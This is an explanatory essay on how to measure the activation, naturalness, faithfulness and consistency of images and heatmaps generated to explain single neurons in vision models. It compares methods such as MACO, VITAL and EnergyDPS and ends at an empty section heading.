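# Measuring the quality and consistency of images and heatmaps produced for single neurons in vision models

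## What is produced to explain a neuron, and what can be measured about it?

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a label, a caption or a list of numbers for other programs to use. It computes this output through layers of neurons, each of which turns numbers from the layer below into a single number, its activation. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work inside, try to establish what a high activation of a given neuron represents. Because the model's input is an image, they mostly explain the neuron with images: photographs on which its activation is high, synthetic pictures that produce an even higher activation, and heatmaps laid over photographs.

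In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the machine-learning methods for visualizing neurons back to this experiment. An artificial network is easier to study than a brain because a researcher can run a whole dataset through it and compute exactly how a neuron's activation would change with each pixel, but the resulting picture still isn't guaranteed to explain the neuron.

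### The unit

Researchers call the thing being explained a unit, because it is not always a single neuron. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) notes that in the literature the word means either one neuron in a fully connected layer or one channel of a convolutional layer. A channel applies the same small filter at every position of the image, producing a grid of activations. To get one number per image, researchers take the grid's mean or maximum. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) treats everything from the pixels up to that number as a single function, written a(x) below, and leaves the choice between mean and maximum to the purpose of the analysis. The mean favours images filled with the pattern the channel responds to, while the maximum favours images with one strong instance of it.

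Much recent work explains sparse-autoencoder features instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number multiplies a fixed direction in the layer's activations, and that direction is the feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used a list ten times as long as the layer was wide, which gave 7,680 features for most of its models. It allowed 38 features to be active at once on any patch of an image.

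### Four pictures of one unit

A researcher might study channel 212, halfway up a network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard image dataset. The researcher runs 50,000 photographs through the network, ranks them by the channel's activation a(x) and takes the nine highest as its top-activating images. Six show chain-link fencing at a zoo, two show tennis rackets and one shows a fishing net. All nine contain mesh, but five of the six fences have a tiger behind them, so the unit may be responding partly to the tiger. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same doubt about a unit that responds to a bird on a branch, because we can't tell from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch is responsible.

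Next she starts from random pixels and optimises an image to maximise a(x). The result is a feature visualisation, here a frame full of overlapping diamond lattices in pink and green. It contains no tiger, which supports mesh as the explanation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), whose method Geirhos and colleagues treat as standard, justifies optimisation mainly by its ability to separate what causes the activation from what merely occurs alongside the cause.

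Each of the two heatmaps describes a single photograph. An activation map is the unit's own grid of activations, stretched to the size of the photograph and laid over it in colour. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does this for sparse-autoencoder features, enlarging a 64 by 64 grid to 128 by 128 pixels. For channel 212, the colour lies along the fence. An attribution map estimates how much each region of the photograph contributed to the unit's response, for instance by covering regions and recording how far a(x) falls. In the imagined case, this map is bright where the wires cross and faintly bright on the tiger's stripes. The two maps can disagree because the activation at one grid position depends on a wide patch of pixels around it, so the pixels that caused a response may be some distance from where the activation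 map shows it.

Colin and colleagues showed participants one synthetic image, nine highly activating photographs and a heatmap for each photograph. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early layers often activate on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so it displays those patches instead of whole photographs.

### How the synthetic image comes about

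Researchers call the optimisation activation maximisation. In one line:

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x is an image, treated as a list of pixel values, and a(x) is the unit's activation on it. The regulariser R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image departs from what its designer considers a reasonable picture. λ sets how heavily that penalty counts against activation, and argmax returns the image x* with the largest activation minus weighted penalty.

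The computer starts with random pixels, calculates how a(x) and R(x) would change with each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the difference, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed. The search reaches a local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

With λ at zero, the result is usually unrecognisable. Nguyen and colleagues ran the procedure without a regulariser on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier, and got fine-grained noise that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would recognise as one. Everything recognisable in a feature visualisation therefore depends on R to some degree. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, describe one of the simplest choices, the sum of the squared pixel values, which limits extreme colours. Total variation, a penalty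 on differences between neighbouring pixels, gives smoother pictures, but *Feature Visualization* points out that such penalties discourage real edges along with the noise. Total variation would therefore be a poor choice for channel 212, whose pattern consists of thin edges. Other methods confine the search to pictures that a separately trained image generator can produce. These look most like photographs, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that nobody can be sure whether a given detail came from the network or from the generator.

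R(x) can be interpreted as −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of natural images. The squared-pixel penalty is then equivalent to modelling photographs as Gaussian noise around an average image, which they plainly are not. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the distribution of images that stays closest to p while reaching a required average activation. This distribution is proportional to p(x)·exp(βa(x)), where β grows with the activation required. Taking logarithms shows that x* is its peak when λ = 1/β.

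The image that maximizes a neuron's activation can look very different from the images that typically activate it, though. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) retells an example from Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that responds to Gaussian noise. A Gaussian peaks at its mean, so the "optimal" image may be a flat grey square, while the images that activate the neuron in practice all look like television static.

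### Units that respond to unrelated things

A monosemantic unit responds to one visual feature, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit in GoogLeNet, a classifier from Google, whose images contain cats, foxes and car bodies. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined the 50 samples that activated each neuron most strongly, and found one neuron that responded to lamps and another that responded to both donuts and carrots. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has neurons, so some neurons have to respond to more than one feature.

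Suppose channel 212 responds to wire mesh and, about two thirds as strongly, to teapots. The formula returns one image, which will show mesh if the search finds the highest peak. Running the search again from other random pixels may not help much, since Nguyen and colleagues report that different starts often converge on similar results. The top nine photographs will also leave out teapots if the strongest teapot ranks sixtieth in the dataset.

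A single image can also be misleading when a unit has one coherent meaning. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose first optimised image had two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When several images were optimised together, with an added term that rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which made fur texture a better interpretation. Photographs from the dataset supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon that resembled dog fur in colour and texture.

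*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes a score for polysemanticity. The method turns each of a unit's example images into a vector, sorts the vectors into two clusters, sums each cluster and measures how much the two sums differ in direction. The score depends on the choice of examples, so if all nine images for channel 212 show mesh, the channel will look monosemantic. Colin and colleagues instead chose sparse autoencoders to get one concept per unit, but whether a particular feature has only one meaning still has to be checked.

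### Judging by eye

For a long time, researchers evaluated these images mostly by looking at them. Zhou and Kainz complained in 2018 that the comparison of top-activating images had no quantitative measure of similarity, and that human observation was ambiguous and error-prone. A year later, Nguyen and colleagues ended their survey by calling for rigorous ways to evaluate activation maximisation, chiefly because a powerful image prior (their name for what R encodes) raises the risk of misleading pictures. They had also compared several methods' output side by side and found that a method by Nguyen and others gave the most natural colours and structure, but conceded that this judgement was subjective.

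One problem is the choice of examples. Leavitt and Morcos warn that researchers cherry-pick, deliberately or not, and that a visualisation can act as a Rorschach test for the viewer. Bykov and colleagues plotted every ImageNet validation photograph by how strongly it activated a classifier's "Siberian husky" output. The top photograph belonged to the category "dogsled", and snowy backgrounds also seemed to raise the score. A figure showing only three huskies would be accurate but would hide both findings.

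Readers also usually have nothing to compare the picture with. Someone who sees a lattice captioned "channel 212" will agree that it looks like mesh, but will not know whether channel 213 would produce the same lattice. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for the output "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes are so alike. For heatmaps, Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 test in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that many methods still produced nearly the same map.

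Testing a picture requires a claim that could prove false, such as "photographs with mesh and no tiger will activate this unit more than 95% of the dataset does," rather than a judgment that it looks right. A strong feeling of understanding is a poor substitute for such a test. Of the six models that Colin and colleagues tested, DINOv2 drew the highest average confidence from participants, 3.68 out of 5, but the lowest score when participants had to point to where its features responded.

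*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of explainable-AI papers, found that 33% evaluated their method only with anecdotal evidence and 58% used some quantitative measure. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that 0.7% had evidence from human evaluation, though its keyword search probably missed some. Neither review deals specifically with pictures of single neurons, but *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) still describes manual inspection as the typical way to decide whether such a picture is reasonable.

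### Five properties

"Quality" covers several properties that can come apart. The measurements in the table are the crudest available.

| Property | Question | A simple measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation reached | How strongly does the image activate the unit? | a(x*) divided by the highest activation on any photograph in a dataset |
| Naturalness | Does the image resemble a photograph? | Distance between the statistics of synthetic images and those of real ones |
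| Faithfulness | Does the image or heatmap reflect what actually drives the unit? | Share of strongly activating photographs that contain what the image shows |
| Consistency | Do images or heatmaps for the same unit agree? | Average similarity across random seeds, methods or inputs |
| Usefulness to a person | Do the pictures help someone predict the unit? | Accuracy on new photographs, compared with guessing |

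Authors use these terms differently. Zhou, Luo and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the requirement that images activate the unit strongly, which is the table's first row. Strong activation and faithfulness are worth distinguishing because Geirhos and colleagues found that feature visualisations usually activate units far more than natural images do, but pass through the network along largely different paths. Bladon and Bent (2026) report a similar result in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, which studies a model that predicts brain activity. Their optimised images activated the model's face region about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did, and they interpret the images as super-stimuli, not as typical examples. Studies commonly measure only one property. The 2022 review distinguishes twelve properties of explanations and counts 73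 papers that measured exactly one, often coherence, which is roughly the fit with what people already expect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that channel 212's strongest photograph, of a fence, gives an activation of 12, and the pink and green lattice gives 48. Ten random seeds produce ten nearly identical lattices, so the lattice scores very high on both activation and consistency. But 400 photographs in the dataset activate the unit above 6, and 160 of them show teapots, so the lattice accounts for only 60% of what drives the unit strongly. Someone who has studied the lattice will correctly predict that a fence activates the unit more than a beach does, but will wrongly expect a weak response to a teapot. The photograph of the tiger behind the fence, by contrast, is natural but reaches only a quarter of the lattice's activation. A viewer who thinks the unit responds to the tiger will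 expect a strong response to other tigers, even without a fence.

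## Does a generated image activate the neuron while still looking natural?

The image generated for channel 212, a pink and green lattice, reached an activation of 48, four times that of the photograph that activated the channel most, but it clearly doesn't look like a photograph. Most newer methods lower the activation somewhat to make the image look more natural, so researchers comparing them have to measure both activation and naturalness.

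### Measuring activation

The raw activation a(x) works well for comparing two images on the same unit, but not for comparing units. In many networks, a unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten would make its activations ten times larger without changing the network's final output. An activation of 48 therefore can't be interpreted until we know what activations other images produce in that unit. A raw maximum also depends on how many images the researcher tried, because the highest activation among 50,000 photographs will usually exceed the highest among 5,000.

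Dividing a(x*) by the highest activation on any natural image removes the scale. This ratio is 4 for the lattice. The activation percentile is the percentage of held-out natural images (ones not used to make x*) that activate the unit less than x* does. Unlike the ratio, it still makes sense when activations are negative, as a classifier's outputs often are. But it can't exceed 100, so lattices with activations of 48 and 13 would get the same percentile.

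In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used a stricter version of the percentile. They compared synthetic images with the 50 ImageNet photographs that activated each neuron most, and calculated the chance that a random synthetic image activated the neuron more than a random photograph from those 50. Averaged over 90 neurons inside ResNet-50, an image classifier, the chance was 56% for their own method, VITAL, 31% for the standard Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*, and 26% for a method called MACO. The Fourier method and MACO explicitly maximise activation, yet their images usually activated the neurons less than the top photographs did. Geirhos and colleagues found the opposite for feature visualisations in general, so it isn't safe to assume that an optimised image is a super-stimulus.

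An image can also reach a high activation only because its pixels line up exactly. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that a small change to an optimised image can reduce the activation, which is why most methods jitter, rotate or crop the image during optimisation. Survival is the average activation over random small shifts and crops, divided by the activation on the untouched image. If a four-pixel shift reduced the lattice's activation from 48 to 6, its survival would be 0.125 and its ratio would fall from 4 to 0.5. The test should use shifts and crops not used during optimisation, and it should apply them to some photographs as well, since photographs also lose activation.

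All these numbers also depend on whether a(x) is the mean or the maximum of a channel's grid. Zhou and colleagues used a mixture of 30% maximum and 70% mean, counting negative values as zero, and report that it was more stable than the maximum alone and reduced repetitive textures.

### Measuring naturalness

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of photographs. The researcher passes both sets through a classifier called Inception and keeps the 2,048 numbers it computes for each image just before its output. Each set then has a mean (μ or ν) and a covariance matrix (A or B), which records how the numbers vary together:

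FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr( A + B − 2(A^½ B A^½)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one number per image, FID would be the squared difference between the two sets' means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. FID is zero when the means and covariances match, even if the sets differ in other ways.

The kernel inception distance (KID) uses the same features but compares images in pairs. A function k scores how similar two images' features are. KID is the average of k over pairs of generated images, plus the average over pairs of photographs, minus twice the average over mixed pairs. Its estimate is right on average for any number of images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), which introduced KID, proves that no estimator of FID has this property. But with few images, a single KID estimate can be much too high or too low. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively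 Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, suspect that this high variance is why few researchers adopted KID.

Small technical choices affect both distances. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work by Parmar and others, who found that common software libraries shrink images differently and that this alone can greatly change FID.

FID and KID score sets of images. For a single image, a researcher can measure its distance to the nearest photographs in a network's embedding, the list of numbers the network computes for an image. Fel and colleagues use photographs of the class the image is supposed to show, and call the result a plausibility score. A hidden unit has no class, so a researcher could use its top-activating photographs instead. Perceptual similarity scores work in much the same way, but researchers mainly use them to compare one unit's images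 with each other.

### FID with only a handful of images

FID overestimates the distance when there are few images. Suppose the 2,048 features are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the generated images come from exactly the same distribution as the photographs, so the true FID is 0. If FID is estimated from nine generated images, small errors in the 2,048 means add about 2,048/9 ≈ 228. Nine images can also vary in only eight directions, so the other 2,040 appear to have no variation, which adds about 3,840. The estimated FID is therefore over 4,000. With 50,000 images, it would be about 21.

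Real Inception features vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the actual error is smaller. Chong and Forsyth measured an FID of 4.33 for the face generator StyleGAN from 50,000 images. But *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the worst case the bias grows as d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of images. It also cites a constructed example from *Demystifying MMD GANs* in which FID estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

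Using the same n for every method doesn't fix this, because the bias depends on the generator. Chong and Forsyth trained two generators with the same architecture, and which one had the better FID depended on the number of images. Since FID falls almost linearly as 1/n shrinks, they compute it at several values of n and extend the line to 1/n = 0. The simplest version doubles the FID of two thirds of the images and subtracts the FID of the remaining third. One of the improved estimators from Chen and colleagues did about as well with 10,000 images as the straight-line method did with 50,000. They also prove that the best possible estimator still needs a number of images proportional to d, so no correction can make an FID from nine images of channel 212 reliable.

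Most papers therefore compute FID on images pooled from many units. But randomly swapping images between units wouldn't change this score, so it can't be used to check whether any image belongs to its unit.

### MACO: natural magnitudes, optimised phases

MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, makes the image natural in one specific respect. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness that cross it at different spacings and angles. Each wave has a magnitude, its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. In photographs, the broad waves are much the strongest. When Fel and colleagues applied the standard Fourier method to a vision transformer, the images had far more energy in fine waves than photographs do. MACO computes the average magnitude r of every wave over ImageNet, holds it fixed, and optimises only the phases φ:

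φ* = argmax E[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))) ]

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, and E averages over random changes τ, here cropping and added noise. The method has no penalty R(x) and no λ to tune. Fel and colleagues optimise phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes is a fairly weak constraint, though, since random phases would still produce cloudy noise with a natural spectrum.

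MACO and the Fourier method were compared on three classifiers, using 500 images for each classifier, with each image maximising one class output. Plausibility distances were 1,097 to 1,473 for MACO and 1,815 to 1,837 for the Fourier method (lower is better). The FIDs were closer, at 231, 242 and 313 for MACO and 250, 258 and 318 for Fourier. With only 500 images, I wouldn't treat the gap of 5 on the last classifier as meaningful. The methods differed most clearly in transferability, with six other classifiers recognising the intended class in 48% to 97% of MACO's images but only 20% to 64% of the Fourier ones. All three measures need a class label, so none of them works on hidden units without modification.

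Fel and colleagues also ran a study with 174 people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy they thought would activate an output unit more. People who had seen MACO images did significantly better than people who had seen Fourier images. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no images.

Later results with MACO vary a lot. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet-50 assigned only 29% of its MACO images to the intended class, and 2% when the images were larger. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) optimised MACO images for the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, and ResNet-50 made the same prediction on 92% of them. For a vision transformer, the figure was 11% with neurons and 99% with sparse-autoencoder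 features. A MACO score therefore applies only to the network, kind of unit and settings tested.

### VITAL: matching the features of real photographs

VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, optimises a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of about 50 reference images. The references are random photographs of the class for an output unit and the most strongly activating patches for a hidden unit. The method doesn't maximise the neuron's activation.

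VITAL sorts the synthetic image's activations and matches them to sorted reference values. Suppose a channel has the activations 3, 0, 9 and 1 at four positions, and the sorted reference values are 0, 1, 2 and 5. VITAL pairs the lowest activation with the lowest reference value, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, so the four positions get the targets 2, 0, 5 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference between the activations and their targets, and most of it comes from the 9, which is too high. An image that repeats a pattern everywhere has too many high values, so this loss discourages repetition without controlling where anything appears.

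VITAL can copy details that its reference patches share by coincidence. For example, if most of channel 212's best patches have a tiger behind the mesh, VITAL will tend to draw a tiger. For hidden units, it therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. The estimate comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the response backwards through the network and divides it among the activations that produced it.

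On ResNet-50's class outputs, with three images per class, the results were:

| Images | ResNet-50 gives the intended class | FID | CLIP gives the intended class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |

DeepInversion is an older method that also uses feature statistics, and CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text. The CLIP column is the most informative, because VITAL optimises for features like those this FID compares, but it isn't a pure measure of naturalness either. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognised 68% of VITAL's images and 65% of real photographs, although the synthetic images are hardly more natural than photographs.

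The FIDs also depend heavily on which network's features are used to compute them. For DenseNet121, VITAL has a lower (better) FID than DeepInversion in ResNet-50's features (79 against 93), but a higher one in DenseNet's own (0.27 against 0.20). MACO and Fourier also swap ranks on two other networks. The paper says that all its FIDs use ResNet-50 features, but the values in its main table match those its supplement lists under each network's own features.

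In another test, Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the references. FID rose from 59 to 113 and CLIP's recognition fell from 67% to 47%, but ResNet-50 still predicted the intended class 99.9% of the time. The network's own response therefore would not have revealed the contamination.

Two user studies compared VITAL with other methods. In the first, 58 volunteers rated how well images matched a class name or a hidden neuron's top patches, and VITAL received far more ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 than the other methods. The volunteers also described some images in their own words, and their descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the true class. The second study, with 42 people, repeated Fel and colleagues' task of choosing between covered photographs. For nine hidden neurons, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier.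 These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, which would make VITAL's lead over MACO eight answers. Nobody did the task without generated images, so we can't tell how much of the 87% came from the photographs alone.

### Sampling a distribution instead of finding a peak

MACO and VITAL both produce a single best image per run. Zhou and colleagues instead aim for the whole distribution mentioned earlier, the one closest to natural images, p, at a required average activation. Among all distributions q whose average activation is at least m, it has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p:

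KL(q‖p) = average over q of log( q(x)/p(x) )

Written out in full, it is q_β(x) = p(x)exp(βs(x))/Z, where s(x) is the unit's activation (a(x) above), Z makes the probabilities sum to one and β is just large enough for the average activation to equal m. To see why, replace p(x) in the divergence with Z·q_β(x)exp(−βs(x)), which is the same thing. For any q this gives:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β·(average of s over q) − log Z

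The average of s is at least m, so the right-hand side is at least KL(q‖q_β) + βm − log Z. Only KL(q‖q_β) depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals q_β, so q_β is the closest distribution to p.

Retrieving top-activating images instead keeps every image at or above a threshold, in its natural proportion, and discards the rest. Suppose 90% of photographs give an activation of 0, 9% give 5 and 1% give 10. Keeping only the photographs at 5 or above gives an average of 5.5, but nine tenths of them are at 5, the minimum. The exponential formula reaches the same average with 29% of images at 0, 32% at 5 and 39% at 10. This is closer to the natural distribution, as measured by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images. The total variation is 0.61 for the exponential formula and 0.90 for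 the threshold.

In my example, almost a third of the images from the closer distribution don't activate the unit at all, because the requirement applies only to the average. Someone who wants four pictures of what channel 212 responds to might reasonably prefer the threshold.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on points in a plane instead of images. Their "natural" distribution was four round clusters, and the score depended on a point's direction from the centre. They adjusted both methods to the same average score and measured the total variation from p:

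| Average score | Exponential formula | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.203 |
| 6 | 0.314 | 0.418 |
| 7 | 0.510 | 0.620 |

Raising the target by 0.08 also changed the formula's distribution less than the threshold's. At an average score of 7, the total variation between the old and new distributions was 0.019 for the formula and 0.035 for the threshold.

For a threshold, total variation from p is the share of the distribution that the threshold discards, so the strictest threshold in the table discards 62%. Picking the top nine of 50,000 photographs discards 99.98%. The toy model confirms the mathematics, but it covers much milder selection than researchers use on real units.

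### EnergyDPS and its six raters

Zhou and colleagues sample images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. At every step, their method, EnergyDPS, predicts the finished image, computes the unit's activation on it, and adjusts the current image to raise that activation. They prove that a diffusion process with the correct guidance would sample exactly from q_β. That guidance cannot be computed in practice, so EnergyDPS approximates it, and also switches the guidance off whenever the activation passes a cap. Its images therefore come from a distribution near q_β, and nobody has measured how near for real photographs.

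Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a prompt that makes a text-to-image generator produce activating pictures. They used 100 features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, which they trained on the vision model DINOv3. The best part of the design is that they tuned all three methods to similar activations, 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer. They then measured picture quality with two automatic scores, and EnergyDPS scored best on both. On QualiCLIP it scored 0.58, against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On NRQM it scored 6.78, against 4.49 for MACO and 6.75 for DiffExplainer, a very small lead over the latter.

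Neither score measures whether the picture is related to the feature. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on faces, EnergyDPS still scored 0.48 on QualiCLIP, higher than either competitor. A generator that makes clean pictures has an advantage here whatever the feature is. The MACO baseline is also doubtful, because their appendix gives it a different full name and describes it as optimising pixels directly, while the original method optimises phases.

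Four people and two AI models then rated the images without knowing which method had made them. For each feature and method they saw four images, described what the images had in common, and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The average ratings were:

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
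| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The paper's main table gives human averages of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS, but these match the averages for only the first three of the four people. With all four included, the averages are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88. EnergyDPS still scores highest, but MACO moves ahead of DiffExplainer.

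All six raters put EnergyDPS first. If the methods were equally good and the raters independent, all six would agree on a winner by chance once in 243 times, and the four people alone once in 27 times, so this is decent evidence that EnergyDPS's images look clearer. The size of the advantage is much less certain. The four people rated EnergyDPS above MACO by 0.13, 0.34, 2.55 and 0.42 points, so person 3 accounts for three quarters of the total. If we treat the four as a random sample of people, the 95% confidence interval for the average advantage runs from about −0.9 to 2.7. Using 100 features makes each person's average more precise, but we still can't tell from it how a fifth person would rate the images.

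The ratings measure whether four images share a clear theme, not whether that theme is correct for the unit. They do depend somewhat on the unit, since GPT-5.4 gave an average of 2.24 to the images EnergyDPS generated for ordinary neurons and 2.90 to those it generated for transcoder features. A set of images with the features shuffled would have been a useful null baseline, because raters might find those images just as clear.

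### Plotting activation against naturalness

Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one after another and recorded the activation and FID each time, on the classifier FlexiViT:

| Method | Activation of the class output | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier with random transformations | 3.2 | 259 |
| MACO, complete | 5.1 | 211 |
| MACO without transparency mask or crops | 8.2 | 299 |
| MACO also without noise | 11.7 | 325 |
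| Fourier without random transformations | 12.4 | 313 |

The complete MACO method beats the complete Fourier method on both measures. Removing the random transformations reverses this ranking on both, though MACO still has a better plausibility score.

Combining activation and FID into one score makes the problem worse, because someone has to choose how much weight to give FID. Fourier without transformations scores highest if we subtract FID/50 from the activation, but the complete MACO scores highest if we subtract FID/10, and the measurements give no reason to prefer either weight. The optimiser's own objective, a(x) − λR(x), is also a merged score, with λ as the weight.

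It is better to plot each method as a curve, with the ratio to the best photograph on one axis and a naturalness measure on the other. Zhou and colleagues collected the data for one such curve, using 2,000 images of one feature at each setting. As they strengthened EnergyDPS's guidance, the average activation rose from 6.2 to 10.3 to 16.2, and the KID relative to unguided images rose from 30 to 49 to 65. The null baseline, the KID between two sets of unguided images, was 0.32. At their reported speed of 96 seconds per image, each point on the curve takes about 53 hours on one high-end processor, so measuring the distance to the nearest photograph is more practical for most units.

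The plot should also include the unit's top-activating photographs, which are natural by definition and have a ratio of at most 1. They make it easy to spot an image that is natural but irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues also tried DEXTER, which searches for a prompt made of ordinary words. For one feature, its best image reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. A combined score that gave enough weight to naturalness would have hidden this difference.

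## Does a generated image show what the neuron responds to in natural images?

A generated image can activate a unit strongly, look natural and still mislead us about what activates the unit in photographs. A unit's activation depends on a weighted sum of the activations of earlier units, and many combinations give the same total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that channel 212 adds twice the activation of a channel for diagonal edges, three times that of a channel for wire crossings and four times that of a channel for contrast between pink and green. A photograph of a fence gives those channels activations of 3, 2 and 0, so channel 212 reaches 6 + 6 = 12. The pink and green lattice gives them 4, 0 and 10, so channel 212 reaches 8 + 40 = 48. The lattice looks like mesh, but five sixths of the channel's activation comes from a colour contrast that fences don't have.

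### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues look for this problem by comparing activations in the layers before the unit. They used units in the last layer of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet), because each of those units stands for one ImageNet class, so we know which photographs should activate it. For the "cat" unit, the check would go as follows:

1. Generate several feature visualisations of the unit, and collect photographs of cats that the network classifies correctly.
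2. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in every layer.
3. In each layer, correlate the activations for the visualisations with those for the cat photographs. The average correlation is v.
4. Correlate cat photographs with each other (average s) and with photographs of other classes (average d).
5. Calculate the layer's score, (v − d)/(s − d).

A score of 1 means that the visualisations resemble cat photographs as much as cat photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that they resemble cat photographs no more than pizza photographs do. The main analysis uses Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranking of the activations and ignores their size. Pearson's correlation and cosine similarity led to the same conclusion.

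Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest holds 802,816 activations per image. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing photographs across all thousand classes would take about 1,800 years, so they picked ten classes at random, generated ten visualisations for each and calculated only some of the correlations.

The scores were close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Low scores near the input would be understandable, since even a good drawing of a cat differs from a photograph in colour and texture. But *Feature Visualization* describes later layers as responding to parts of objects, and a picture that explains the "cat" unit should share those parts with real cats. The rise in the last third is weak reassurance, because the optimiser directly raises the activation of a last-layer unit, so the layers just before it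 have to respond much as they do to real cats, however the earlier layers processed the image.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading.

### Other reasons for a low score

The check compares whole layers position by position, so two images of a cat's face may correlate poorly if the face is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The cat's position also varies between photographs, but a feature visualisation often repeats one pattern across the whole frame, which may lower its score further. Averaging each channel over all positions before correlating would reduce this effect.

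The score is also unstable where s and d are close together. If photographs of the same class correlate at 0.30 and photographs of different classes at 0.28, an error of 0.01 in v changes the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues excluded only the layers where the gap was below 0.01, and smoothed the curve over seven layers.

Many activations in a layer have no effect on the neuron being studied. Görgün and colleagues show an example from ResNet-50 in which the target neuron detects an animal's ear. One earlier channel is active on the ears and another on the background, but only the first contributes to the neuron's response. Whole-layer correlation counts both channels. Weighting activations by their contribution, as VITAL does, would make the correlation a better comparison of the paths that lead to the neuron.

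A reviewer asked whether visualisations fail simply because they differ from the network's training data. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated s and d with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs on which standard models lose 10–15% accuracy, and with NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

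However, this control pairs unusual photographs with other unusual photographs, while the original check pairs a visualisation with an ordinary photograph. Pairing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer match. If the drawings also scored near 0, the check would be giving low scores to any change of style.

An image can also pass for the wrong reason. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, even though the cow does not affect the unit's response.

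### Starting from a photograph

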